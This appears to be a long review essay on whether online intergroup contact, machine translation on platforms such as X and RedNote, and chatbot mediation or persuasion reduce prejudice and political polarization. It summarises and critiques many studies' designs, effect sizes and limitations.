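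*Can intergroup contact on social media improve intergroup relations?* (2025) describes three studies with 646 participants, which also drew on observations of 193,225 social media users. Participants who had more contact with other groups on social media were less prejudiced and behaved better towards them, both when compared at one moment and when followed over time. But when the researchers ran an experiment that changed the racial mix of the accounts posting to participants' real Twitter feeds, they found no effect on attitudes or behaviour.

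Without the experiment, the link over time would have looked like fairly good evidence that contact works. Seeing a stranger's posts is a weak form of contact, but most of the studies in Voronin and Stieglitz's review examined that form.

*Social Media-Enabled Intergroup Contact* (Voronin, Abramova and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result from a three-day randomised experiment on 218 Instagram users in Germany. Participants who came to see Middle Eastern people in Germany as warmer and more competent were also more willing to help them and less willing to harm them. They also became less inclined to harm LGBTQ people, who had taken no part in the contact. The experiment was small and short, so it is worth repeating but is not enough to dismiss the null result from Twitter.

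### Why the averages may be too high

Research on face-to-face contact has had similar problems for decades. The best-known meta-analysis, by the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, covered 515 studies and concluded that contact reduces prejudice. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, point out that only 5 per cent of those studies assigned contact at random, and that only eight of the randomised ones measured prejudice a day or more after the contact.

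An updated review that added newer research included 27 randomised studies that measured outcomes at least a day after contact between the groups. The average effect was 0.39 SD, and 24 of the 27 effects that could be calculated were favourable. But the three studies with analysis plans published in advance averaged only 0.016 SD, compared with 0.451 SD for the rest. In one of the three, Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria took computer classes for 16 weeks. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in segregated classes but were no less prejudiced.

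Larger studies also found weaker effects, as would happen if researchers published only their successes. Suppose that contact has no effect and that only favourable, statistically significant results are published. With 25 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.55 SD, so every published study of that size would report an improvement of at least 0.55 SD. With 1,000 in each group, the published improvement could be as small as 0.09 SD. When Paluck, Green and Green extended the trend in their data to a hypothetical study of infinite size, the predicted effect was about zero, but the estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 0.46 SD more prejudice to 0.43 SD less.

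Imperato and colleagues checked the online studies for selective publication and found no sign of it, but they had only three unpublished sets of results, all from the same research group. According to Voronin and Stieglitz, most studies of contact on social media measure only immediate or short-term effects. The average of 0.29 SD from online experiments is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

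### Conversations between political opponents

Some of the most informative trials paired people from opposing parties for conversation. In 2020, Combs, Tierney and colleagues invited Republicans and Democrats to test a new chat app (*Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, 2023). The invitation didn't mention politics. Each participant got a pseudonym and a partner from the other party, and was asked to send 14 thoughtful replies over a week about either immigration or gun control. People in the control group wrote an essay on the same topic.

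Several days later, all of them answered what appeared to be an unrelated survey about health. The analysis covered 1,419 people. Completing at least ten exchanges reduced polarization by 0.22 SD (0.04 to 0.41) on an index that combined feelings about the parties with opinions on the topic. Opinions shifted by 0.19 SD and feelings improved by 0.14 SD, though the improvement in feelings could have been due to chance.

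The app falsely told some participants that their partner belonged to their own party. These participants depolarized about as much as those who knew the truth (0.26 and 0.25 SD). Contact theory does not easily explain this, because a Democrat who thinks she is talking to another Democrat has no new reason to like Republicans. But she may find it easier to reconsider her view of immigration when someone she takes for an ally disagrees with her. The groups were too small for a precise comparison, so this explanation remains a guess.

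The overall result is not very secure either. Lacko and Prošek (2025) reanalysed the data and reproduced the published calculations. But when they used Bayesian methods to compare each result with the possibility of no effect, the data favoured an effect for only two results.

In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired strangers from opposing parties on video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people talked for about 12 minutes about their perfect day. Everyone had a partner from the other party, but the researchers told only some participants this. Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 points warmer on the feeling thermometer (0.34 SD) than those who didn't. Both groups had the same kind of conversation, so the difference is the effect of knowing that an agreeable partner votes for the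 other side.

The second experiment, with 338 people, produced a similar gain of 0.41 SD from the same topic. Other pairs, who discussed what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about the other one, did not become significantly warmer towards the other party's voters. Participants who explained what they liked about their own party also felt less listened to.

The successful conversations reduced affective polarization, but they did not clearly change people's policy views, their support for cooperation between the parties in Congress, or their willingness to vote against a candidate of their own party who violated democratic norms.

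Combs's participants did talk about politics, and became less polarized. One likely reason the two studies differ is that Combs's participants discussed a single policy. As Santoro and Broockman note, ordinary supporters of opposing parties often agree on particular issues. Two such supporters might discover that they both want better trains, but they are bound to disagree if asked to explain why they vote as they do. The studies also conflict less than they first appear to, because one found its clearest changes in opinions and the other in feelings.

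### Exchanges between students

A virtual exchange brings together students from different countries online, usually for several weeks. Schumann and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, in which Dutch and English students exchanged text messages for three weeks. Some saw their partners' first names and photographs, and others saw only initials and the name of the university. Among the identifiable students, Dutch and English opinions on matters such as the monarchy and legalising drugs moved closer together. Among the anonymous students, nationality became more prominent and opinions moved further apart.

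The same length of contact thus reduced issue polarization in one version of the exchange and increased it in the other. The experiment measured opinions, not liking, and these changes took place during the exchange, so it is not evidence of lasting goodwill between nations. Dutch and English students also had no serious quarrel to begin with.

In a longer programme in Australia, also described by Schumann and colleagues, Muslim and Christian pupils from separate religious schools chatted by text for eight weeks with a partner of their own or the other religion. After two sessions of getting to know each other, they worked out how their religions could contribute to an environmentally sustainable Australia. Two weeks after the programme, pupils with a partner from the other religion were less biased and less anxious about the other group, and knew more about it. A year after the programme,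 their bias had fallen further.

Schumann and colleagues also ran two experiments on anonymity in which people worked by text with a member of another group. On the whole, participants' negative feelings declined. In the second experiment, hiding the partner's name and photograph made the partner seem less present, and participants who felt their partner was less present enjoyed the conversation less and were more prejudiced. Combs's app shows that conversations under pseudonyms can still succeed, at least when each person has one partner for a week and a definite subject to discuss.

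### What separates success from failure

Cooperation has the best support of the conditions Allport proposed. In Imperato and colleagues' data, experiments that told participants to cooperate reduced prejudice by 0.35 SD, compared with 0.15 SD in those that did not. A shared goal, the backing of an authority and holding more than one session made no detectable difference. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, and only six lacked instructions to cooperate. In the face-to-face research that Paluck, Green and Green reviewed, no randomised study with a delayed measurement had deliberately varied any of Allport's conditions.

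Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues (2025), in *Defusing political animosity in the United States*, built an online quiz game in which Republicans and Democrats play as partners. The partners communicate in real time, and both benefit from working together. The researchers tested the game in five experiments and report that it can reduce animosity even though the players are anonymous.

These trials suggest that it helps to give two people something they can do well together, such as a quiz, a school project or a pleasant conversation. Contact is less promising when people only see an outgroup's posts, or when the task requires them to defend their own side. The severity of the conflict may matter less than expected. Imperato and colleagues judged that nine of the effects they collected came from bitter conflicts, such as those between Jews and Muslims in the Middle East, and these nine averaged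 0.43 SD. But most participants in these studies had presumably not taken part in violence, and some had chosen the contact.

### Few volunteers and fading effects

Feed changes can reach everyone who uses a platform, but a conversation requires two people to turn up. Santoro and Broockman screened 7,756 people for their first experiment, and only 478 (6 per cent) ended up in a conversation. If all 478 had gained 9 points and nobody else had changed, the average gain among everyone screened would have been about half a point. Reluctance explains only some of the losses, because the researchers invited just 4,506 of the people they screened, and about half of the 986 who entered the online room never managed to start a conversation. A better-run service could reach more people, but Combs and colleagues also had trouble persuading people to download an unfamiliar app.

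The people who most need to meet their political opponents may be the ones who avoid doing so. In a field experiment in Brazil, *Breaking the Bubble* (Blattner and Rasocha, 2025) paid participants well to meet supporters of the other side, so that it could also study people who would normally refuse. It found that the most hostile partisans avoid such meetings, a pattern it calls a "segregation trap".

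Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi, in *Talking across the Aisle*, found a milder version of this among Americans. Participants preferred to talk to someone from their own party because they expected a conversation with someone from the other party to be less pleasant and less informative. A service that relies on volunteers will therefore mostly attract people who are already fairly open to the other side, unless it pays others to take part or changes what they expect from these conversations.

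The benefits may not have to fade. The 9-point gain in Santoro and Broockman's experiment had disappeared after three months. Santoro and Broockman suggest that a brief chat gives people little new information to think about, and that people then return to the surroundings that made them hostile. But Tripodi reports in *Bridging the divide* that Braghieri and colleagues also used video conversations, about political facts, and affective polarization was still lower three months later. The subject of the conversation may explain the difference, though nobody has directly compared the two kinds of conversation.

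Longer programmes have a better record. Lemmer and Wagner (2015), in *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab?*, found that improvements in ethnic attitudes persisted for at least a month after contact programmes ended. Only 25 of their comparisons, with 1,650 participants, measured attitudes after that long, while 123 measured them shortly after the programmes, so they had much less evidence for lasting change than for immediate change.

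Eight weeks of supervised chats, as in Australia, take much more of a school's resources than 12 minutes of video. They also require an institution that both groups attend or trust, such as a school, and participants who share a language.

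## Machine translation and contact across languages

Long exchanges between groups usually need a shared language, and machine translation could remove that requirement. In the spring of 2026, X began automatically translating foreign posts and recommending them to users. Researchers have measured translation's effect on trade fairly well, but they know much less about its effect on how people in different countries feel about each other.

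Translation on a social media platform can affect those feelings in three ways. It lets people understand posts they couldn't read before. The platform also chooses which of these posts to show, and its choice may make the people who wrote them look good or bad. Finally, a post can lose its context, so that a foreign reader understands every word but misses the joke.

Suppose a man in Osaka complains online about noisy French tourists. Machine translation lets a woman in Lyon read the complaint, but the feed algorithm determines whether she sees it or his post about his favourite French film. Unlike his regular followers, she doesn't know that he runs a bar and grumbles about all his customers.

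### Trade and blame

The best-measured benefit of machine translation is commercial. In 2014 eBay replaced Bing's translations with its own, better system, which at first worked mainly between English and Spanish, according to MIT News. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) found in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* that the new system increased exports on the site by 10.9 per cent. Since eBay already offered translations, this figure measures the value of better translation, and the gain over having none may well be larger.

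The study shows that language had been an obstacle to trade, but it doesn't show that buyers and sellers came to understand each other as people. A buyer in Mexico who wants a second-hand guitar pedal needs to know whether it works and what the postage costs. She doesn't need to know how the seller feels, and he can sell it to her while disliking Mexicans. Regular dealings might create some goodwill, but the economists measured only sales. Trade also doesn't always prevent hostility, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

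A laboratory experiment came closer to measuring feelings. When a foreign partner's message reads badly, the reader can blame either the partner or the software. In *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters which one people blame. They paired 32 English-speaking American students with native Mandarin speakers in another room. One partner had a map showing a route and had to guide the other by text message to draw the same route on a map with slightly different landmarks.

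Some of the Mandarin speakers typed in English, while others wrote in Chinese and Google Translate converted their messages. Whichever was true, the researchers told half of the English speakers that software was translating their partner's messages and the other half that their partner was writing in English. Because what they said was sometimes false, they could separate the effect of believing that software was translating from the effect of the software itself.

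People who believed that software was translating blamed their partner less for misunderstandings than people who did not (1.28 against 1.64 on a seven-point scale). They also had a better impression of the partner (5.21 against 4.42), whether or not the software was actually in use. The belief also made people much more willing to work with the same partner again (4.97 against 3.27), but only when the partner was actually writing in English. Gao and colleagues suspect that people who expected clumsy machine translation were pleasantly surprised by a person's imperfect English.

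With only 16 people in each belief group, the margin of error is about ±0.7 SD, so the true effects are probably smaller than the reported ones. The pairs were cooperating on a harmless task, and few people blamed their partner much in any condition. Still, the result is a reason to worry about translation that readers don't notice, because they will attribute its mistakes to the writer.

In *Understanding Cross-lingual Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication*, Lim, Cosley and Fussell (2022) compared how readers judged the intentions of people who emailed in English as a common language and people who used machine translation. They point out that both methods create difficulties. A polite request can sound like an order with either method.

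### Americans on RedNote

In January 2025, as the United States prepared to ban TikTok, more than three million English-speaking users moved to RedNote, a Chinese platform for posts about topics such as food, fashion and travel. Many called themselves "TikTok refugees". RedNote added built-in translation on 18 January, within days of their arrival.

*Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026) analysed 6,723 comments on the company's posts about the new translation feature and found that 78 per cent of those expressing an opinion were positive. Approval was lower for translated private messages, where 38 per cent of opinions were negative. These opinions, posted under the company's own advertisements, are about the software and don't show whether Chinese users liked the Americans.

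Many people tested the feature with slang, abbreviations or coded text, and were impressed when it worked them out. Fewer tried ordinary sentences. He warns that such tests could lead people to accept translations uncritically. A system that recognises a fashionable abbreviation can still get the tone of an everyday remark wrong.

Users also helped each other with tasks that software does badly. Many newcomers asked for a Chinese name. *Tower of Babel in Cross-Cultural Communication* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 70,614 comments on 318 such requests and identifies more than 40 ways of devising a name from its sound, its meaning or the look of its characters. For example, a commenter might suggest Mòlì, which means "jasmine", to a woman called Molly because the two names sound alike. A program that translates Mòlì as "jasmine" gets the meaning right but loses the similarity in sound.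 Some commenters explained their suggestions, which gave newcomers the reasons missing from the translation.

A naming request gives a stranger something easy and pleasant to do, much like the conversations about a perfect day that made American partisans feel warmer toward each other. But names can contain jokes or judgements that the recipient doesn't catch, so some exchanges were less friendly than they looked to the newcomer. Feng and colleagues also kept only requests that had drawn a lot of attention or a reply from the person who posted them, so their data leave out newcomers whom everyone ignored.

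*Rejection or Inclusion in the Emotion–Identity Dynamics of TikTok Refugees on RedNote* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of conversations. The researchers collected 1,862 posts and 403,054 comments, and analysed 424 posts with 89,954 comments after filtering. They used a language model to rate the comments for ten emotions, including pride, joy, anger and contempt.

The emotions depended heavily on the subject. Chinese users responded to posts about culture mostly with pride and praise, but political posts drew a lot of contempt and anger, especially from commenters who took China's side. Commenters who took the foreigners' side expressed the strongest negative emotions on every subject. Posts about people's appearance produced the most balanced exchanges.

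Only 13 of the 424 posts were about politics. RedNote's overall friendliness may therefore have come in good part from what people talked about, and perhaps from the platform's algorithm, which Li and colleagues describe as favouring "positive energy". The same users might have got on much worse on a platform full of political news.

Li and colleagues also write that Chinese users were curious and open at first, but that history, geopolitics and cultural distance later influenced how they treated the newcomers, and that they began to draw boundaries based on language, looks and nationality. This is plausible, but we should treat it as an informed impression, because it comes from the study's introduction and the main findings compare subjects and loyalties rather than earlier and later weeks. The Americans who joined a Chinese platform were also unusually open to meeting Chinese people, so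 we can't infer much from their welcome about how a random sample of Americans would have been received.

### Friendly videos about China

*Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether friendly material from abroad changes people's opinions of a country. About 8,600 Americans each spent four minutes on a copy of the TikTok app built for the study. Some saw videos by influencers who praise China, others saw videos by Chinese state media, and a third group saw only videos unrelated to China or politics. Four fifths of the participants could skip videos as they would on TikTok, while the rest had to watch whatever came up.

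The influencers improved people's opinions of China, including its economy, culture and political system. Each additional minute of their videos raised favourability by 0.1 on a four-point scale. State media videos lowered it by 0.05 a minute, although the researchers had predicted that they would raise it. The most effective influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state media videos that lowered favourability most criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power.

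All the videos were in English, so the experiment doesn't test translation. It does show that an audience's response to another country's media depends heavily on which material they see. Both sets of videos promoted the same country to the same kind of audience, but one set made viewers like the country less.

The experiment is weaker evidence about empathy, because someone can admire Shenzhen's electric buses without knowing what the passengers think. American and European influencers were about as persuasive as Chinese ones, which suggests the effect didn't depend on getting to know a Chinese person. The researchers measured opinions straight after the videos, so the change may have faded by the next day. Neither kind of video affected how many people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen, though a person could like China more and still want to sign.

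### What happened on X

Before 2026, users of X had to press a button to translate a post. On 29 March 2026, Elon Musk, who owns the platform, wrote that its AI model, Grok, was beginning to translate posts from other languages and recommend them. *La traduction par IA, nouvel eldorado des radicalités en ligne* (Mendès France, 2026) reports that the change had reached the whole world about a week later. X changed what people could read and what it showed them at almost the same time, so the effects of the two changes are very hard to separate.

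The first exchanges were cheerful. Pirate Wires (2026) describes many Japanese posts appearing in American feeds. One came from a man who hosts "honky tonk" events in Japan and wanted Americans to know that there were Japanese people like him. Another user admired a photograph of American men at a barbecue. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, called the episode "the largest cultural exchange in history".

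Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* reports that a manga artist's story about meeting American soldiers at a grill restaurant was viewed about 24 million times. Former soldiers replied with their own memories. This is closer to contact than reading a foreign newspaper, because people on both sides were talking about something they had in common.

In *推特是全世界人民的弱智吧*, the Chinese writer 黄瓜汽水 (2026) found people from many countries recognising each other's complaints. A Spanish speaker said that nobody would hire people with tattoos, and Asian users were surprised to learn that the prejudice existed elsewhere. A Turkish user admitted that at 23 they still threw down their phone and pretended to study whenever someone came into the room. The article also describes Indian users who invented a Chinese caste system and illustrated it with pictures from other places.

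Friendly exchanges of this kind predate automatic translation. Automaton's *Japanese netizens and Nigerian engagement farmers form miraculous friendship* describes one from 2024, between Japanese users and Nigerians who had been posting irrelevant replies under popular posts to earn money from views. Some of the friendships of 2026 might also have formed without the new feature, though probably not all.

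By October some of the exchanges had turned nasty. *Why French and Japanese X Users Declared War On Each Other* (Allen, 2026) traces a quarrel to protests and riots in France. Japanese users shared pictures of the riots as a warning about immigration, and some of the pictures were false. On 19 October a Japanese account with nearly 200,000 followers posted a fabricated image of a gang robbing and stripping an elderly couple, and commented that Japan would soon look the same. The post got more than 29,000 likes.

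French speakers answered with insults about Japan. One post saying that without manga and food the Japanese were "just Nazis" got more than 106,000 likes. Two Japanese replies about France's defeat in 1940 got 66,000 and 41,000 likes. On 24 October, a French speaker's joke about the Hiroshima bomb got more than 324,000 likes.

Allen thinks automatic translation is part of the explanation, because it brought the insults to people who would otherwise never have read them. That seems right, and users understood one another's words well enough to be offended. But translation wasn't the only cause. People could understand a fabricated photograph without translation, and the quarrel also depended on riots, an existing argument about immigration and people willing to joke about Hiroshima.

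As with Serbian radio in Croatia, people were overhearing messages meant for others, but on a far larger scale. Unlike the radio listeners, they could also reply, which could do good or harm.

### Who gains a foreign audience

A platform that recommends foreign posts can give readers a false picture of a country even if it translates every word correctly. The Japanese YouTuber Kanon Aoki, cited by Unseen Japan, argues that a small, noisy minority writes most of the hostile Japanese posts. Foreigners who see them may conclude that most Japanese people think that way. X's algorithm favoured political activists over news organisations in the American experiment. This gives some reason for concern, though the experiment did not test foreign posts.

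Activists have noticed that translation can bring them foreign audiences. Mendès France describes how Brivael Le Pogam, a French entrepreneur close to the far right, gained an international audience while writing in French. Musk replied to him, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, reposted him. After using images of violence in France on 17 October to appeal to foreigners, Le Pogam said he had gained 40,000 followers in two weeks and largely credited translation. This is his own account, and influencers have reasons to exaggerate their reach. Mendès France argues more broadly that radical audiences used to be confined to their own languages but can now gather around an influencer anywhere.

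A French nationalist and an American nationalist may reach a kind of understanding, each feeling that the other knows exactly what he means, while both grow more hostile to immigrants. Anyone who counted friendly replies across languages as a hopeful sign would include theirs.

Ziegler (2026) reports in *Nutzer aus dem Ausland schüren in den sozialen Netzwerken Stimmung gegen Ausländer* that growing numbers of foreign users pose as Japanese, post about supposed experiences in Japan and stir up hostility to foreigners there. Automatic translation makes this pretence easier to keep up, since readers who see everything in their own language have one less clue that the writer is foreign. Readers who use these accounts to learn what Japanese people think will be misled.

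Governments can use translated posts too. *X's auto-translation feature exposes Japan's wartime denialism to the world* (People's Daily Online, 2026), from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, welcomes the feature for showing foreigners Japanese users' denial of wartime atrocities. Such denial exists, and foreigners may reasonably want to know about it. But the newspaper has a political interest in making Japan look bad, and the article is not evidence of how common denial is or how readers reacted.

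### Words nobody wrote

In other cases the translation itself caused the trouble. On 28 October Ryosei Akazawa, Japan's trade minister, posted in Japanese that he had met Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh. X's English translation replaced Rahman's name with that of Sheikh Hasina, the former prime minister, who fled to India after an uprising in 2024. According to The Straits Times' *Lost in translation?* (2026), Akazawa complained of three such errors. After he met Kuwait's oil minister online, the translation named Qatar's energy minister instead, and it also got the American commerce secretary's name wrong.

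Akazawa worried that people in Bangladesh would think he didn't know who their prime minister was. Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests he was right to worry, because readers who don't suspect the software are more likely to blame the person. It helped that newspapers around the world will print a minister's complaint, but an ordinary user may never find out that X has mistranslated their post.

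According to Unseen Japan, automatic translation made such mistakes harder to spot by removing the "Translate" button. Readers who pressed it knew that the text came from a machine, but many now just see a post in their own language. The errors have also become more fluent. X's software turned the title of one Japanese work into the title of an unrelated one. The author Yuu Kamiya, who speaks Japanese and Portuguese, complained in July that it "displays things that were never written". *Twitter’s “AI” translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography* (Holwerda, 2026), a blog post by a former translator, describes harmless posts to which X's translation had added obscene descriptions.

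Translations from Japanese are especially prone to such errors because Japanese writers often leave out who did what. A post that reads only "finally did it" could be a boast, a reproach or news about somebody else. Friends know which from earlier conversation, but the software has to guess, and its translation doesn't mark the guess.

Even a perfect translation would not give new readers what the writer and the intended readers already knew about each other. Writers also lose control over who reads them. 黄瓜汽水 mentions a man who lamented an embarrassing physical shortcoming in Spanish and then asked why so many people had come to read it. The translation was presumably accurate, but he hadn't expected such a wide audience.

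### How to measure the net effect

These stories don't show whether automatic translation on X has done more good or harm. Journalists chose them because they were striking, and millions of dull or mildly pleasant exchanges went unreported. Like counts don't help much either, because although the joke about Hiroshima got about four times as many likes as the manga artist's story, nobody knows what the people who liked them thought of Japan before or afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing X users' feelings about other nations with and without automatic translation.

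Comparing surveys from before and after March 2026 would not be enough, because other events also change how people see a country. Researchers need people who did not get translations, so that they can subtract one change from the other:

effect = change among people with translation − change among people without it

Suppose that between March and June, Americans with translation went from rating Japan at 70 on a feeling thermometer to 69, while those without it went from 70 to 66, perhaps because of a trade dispute. Translation would have made the first group's opinions 3 points warmer than they would otherwise have been, even though their ratings fell. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without translation, which random assignment makes likely.

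A platform could separate the three effects by randomly assigning users to four kinds of feed. One would contain no foreign posts. The other three would contain equal numbers of translated posts from the same country, as follows:

- posts drawn at random, with a plain translation
- posts that the algorithm expects to get the most engagement, with a plain translation
- posts drawn at random, with the original text and a short note on the context

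| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Random posts against no foreign posts | The effect of being able to read ordinary people from that country |
| Engaging posts against random posts | The effect of the algorithm's choice |
| Random posts with context against random posts without it | The harm done by unclear origin and missing context |

Besides warmth, researchers should measure how accurately American participants guess Japanese opinions, to see whether they are learning about the country or merely growing fonder of it. Researchers could also count abusive replies. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about ±0.03 SD, small enough to detect effects the size of those Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts on X. The trial would need to last for months because the feature's novelty probably made the first weeks on X unusually friendly.

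Such a trial would measure the effects on readers but not on writers. A Japanese user who suddenly gets thousands of foreign replies, some of them abusive, may come to dislike foreigners or stop posting. To measure that, the platform would also have to choose at random whose posts it translates.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Threads tests automatic post translations*, reported on 6 December that Meta's platform Threads was testing automatic translation of Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts into English for its American users. If Meta assigns translation at random and withholds it from some users for long enough, a survey of both groups could provide the first good estimate of translation's net effect.

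## Experiments in which chatbots listened, argued or mediated

Automatic translation only passes on what people write to each other. A chatbot can also suggest a kinder reply, draft a statement that both sides might accept, or take the opponent's place in the conversation. Since 2022, researchers have tested all three as ways to reduce political division, mostly among Americans.

Papers on these experiments tend to treat three different results as one. If Anna spends ten minutes discussing the petrol tax with a bot, her opinion of the tax may move closer to that of Ben, who disagrees with her. She may feel warmer towards people who think as Ben does. Or she may just have enjoyed the chat and want to talk to the bot again, with no change in her opinion or in her feelings towards people like Ben.

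### Helping people talk to each other

In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues invited 1,574 Americans to chat online with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, GPT-3, an early language model, suggested ways for one person to make their messages more polite or acknowledge their partner's view. Partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversation 4 percentage points better than people in unassisted chats did, and were 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views in general. Opinions on guns moved no more than in unassisted chats, and the benefits had disappeared nearly three months later.

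In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to draft statements that a divided group could accept, and tested it on 5,734 people. According to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health), participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases. Disagreement within groups fell after mediated discussions but not after unmediated ones.

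Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested whether suggested messages affect whom people choose to talk to, a choice Argyle's participants did not have. In 80 half-hour sessions, 711 people discussed a controversial topic in small chat rooms and could move between rooms. When the suggestions took account of other people's views, participants sorted themselves less by opinion. Sorting hardly changed when the suggestions drew only on the writer's own view, or when the researchers told people to write considerately but gave them no suggestions.

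Many participants used few or none of the suggestions, but conversations still became more positive, which probably encouraged people to stay in mixed rooms. So, at least for half an hour, a friendlier tone may weaken people's preference for their own type, which drives separation in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the Habermas Machine's developers, describes the system's procedure and shortcomings. Each member of a group first writes an opinion, for example on lowering the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms included.

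The simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than the drafting did. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but those revised after the criticisms gave minority views more than proportional weight, which could be seen as a fault or a safeguard. Tessler and colleagues say the method needs further technical and theoretical work before it can fulfil its promise in public decisions. Opinions within the groups converged, but members can accept the same statement without liking each other any better.

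Other forms of mediation have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), small groups discussed how to allocate money to charities, and members felt about as satisfied and as heard with an AI facilitator as without one. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), the AI's main role was to interview people about their experiences of policy questions. A display then showed these experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, those who explored the display reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's perspectives, even though the decisions had gone against their wishes.

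### Bots that argue back

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two experiments conducted in early 2025 with 508 and 527 Americans. Participants were asked for their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy. The language model GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. One version of the bot was blunt. Another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

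In the two experiments combined, both bots made opinions less extreme than the chat about firefighters did, by 0.28 SD for the blunt bot and 0.27 SD for the listening one. That is about a third of a step on an 11-point scale, among people who had started about four steps from the middle. In the first experiment alone, the differences could have been due to chance. The bot's style had no detectable effect on opinions.

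The bots' style did affect how participants felt about people on the other side. On a feeling thermometer for "a person who would disagree" on the issue, the listening bot raised ratings by 0.23 SD compared with the control group and by 0.55 SD compared with the blunt bot. The second figure is larger because the blunt bot lowered ratings. But the evidence of harm is mixed, because participants who talked to the blunt bot rated such a person no worse on traits such as meanness and intelligence than those who chatted about firefighters.

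Participants who had talked to the listening bot were 1.35 SD more willing to talk to their bot again than those who had talked to the blunt one, but only 0.29 SD more willing to talk to a human opponent. They also wrote more considerately to the bot, but not when they later wrote to another participant on a different topic. Hruschka and Appel measured everything straight after the chats, so their study can't show whether these effects lasted.

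In the first experiment in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), 811 Americans gave their opinion of aid to Ukraine on a seven-point scale and then talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. Walter had excluded anyone who chose the middle option, which was to keep aid at its current level. He instructed the bot to move the treatment group towards that option. Most people did not change their answer, but the treatment group's average distance from the middle fell by 0.39 points more than the control group's, and the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points.

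About a month later, 70 per cent of the participants took a second survey, which Walter had disguised as an unrelated study. The effect on opinions was still statistically significant, and the disguise makes it less likely that people were just trying to please him.

The size of the effect is less certain. Walter calls the control bot neutral, but he instructed it to make people feel validated and leave "with stronger confidence in their chosen stance". Part of the 0.39-point effect may come from the control bot discouraging people from changing their minds. Hruschka and Appel had a better control group but no follow-up, so neither study gives a reliable estimate of the lasting effect.

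The Ukraine bot changed opinions without making people feel warmer towards their opponents. Participants reported understanding their opponents better, but their thermometer ratings were no higher than the control group's. The bot's arguments evidently worked even though participants enjoyed the chat less and trusted the bot less than the control group did.

Walter's second experiment, with 838 people, was about opinions on reducing immigration. It compared GPT-4o with human persuaders, who earned a $1 bonus if they changed their partner's opinion, and with a written list of the same arguments. Opinions moved towards the middle in all three groups, though the change in the human group was not statistically significant. The list produced the largest shift, but the differences between the groups were not significant either.

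This study had no follow-up, so the month-long effect is established only for Ukraine. It also had no untreated group, which would have shown how far answers moved without persuasion. Walter had again excluded people who started in the middle, so the average would have drifted towards the middle if some participants forgot their first answer or ticked a box carelessly the second time.

People enjoyed the AI chat more than talking to a human persuader or reading the list. Learning something new and trusting the source predicted whether they changed their minds, but enjoyment did not. When participants could share $1 with someone who held the opposing view, they gave about 20 to 25 cents on average, regardless of treatment.

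### Bots that play a party member

Bots can also pose as ordinary supporters of a party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 Americans. In one, 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes either asking a "Republican" bot about environmental policy or debating cats versus dogs with another bot. Those who talked to the Republican bot then rated Republicans 9.75 points warmer than the others did (0.46 SD). A week later the difference was 1.03 points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers combined this follow-up with one from an earlier experiment, they found a remaining effect of 0.12 SD.

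The task itself may explain part of the immediate effect. The researchers told one group to find out how Republicans think, and people who have just tried to understand somebody may give kinder ratings regardless of what they heard.

The results of another study fit the theory that corrected beliefs reduce dislike, but the study had no control group. After ten minutes with a bot representing the other party, 500 people guessed that party's views on green products more accurately. Those whose guesses were more accurate afterwards also felt warmer towards the party, even after adjusting for where they had started. The bots were inaccurate, too. On a five-point scale of support for green products, the Republican bot scored 3.08 and real Republicans 3.73. Democrats still learned from it because their guesses were even further off. Such a bot could mislead people on a subject they already understand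 fairly well.

Many people avoided their opponents in the previous experiments with human partners. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this reluctance by asking how long people would spend contemplating their own death to escape three minutes of talk about immigration. The average was 9.65 minutes if the partner was a human opponent and 5.06 if it was a bot. In another experiment, 1,069 people chose between a real conversation with an opponent and three minutes of thinking about death. After talking to a bot from the other party, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent after debating cats and dogs. The effect is modest, but participants had to carry out their choice.

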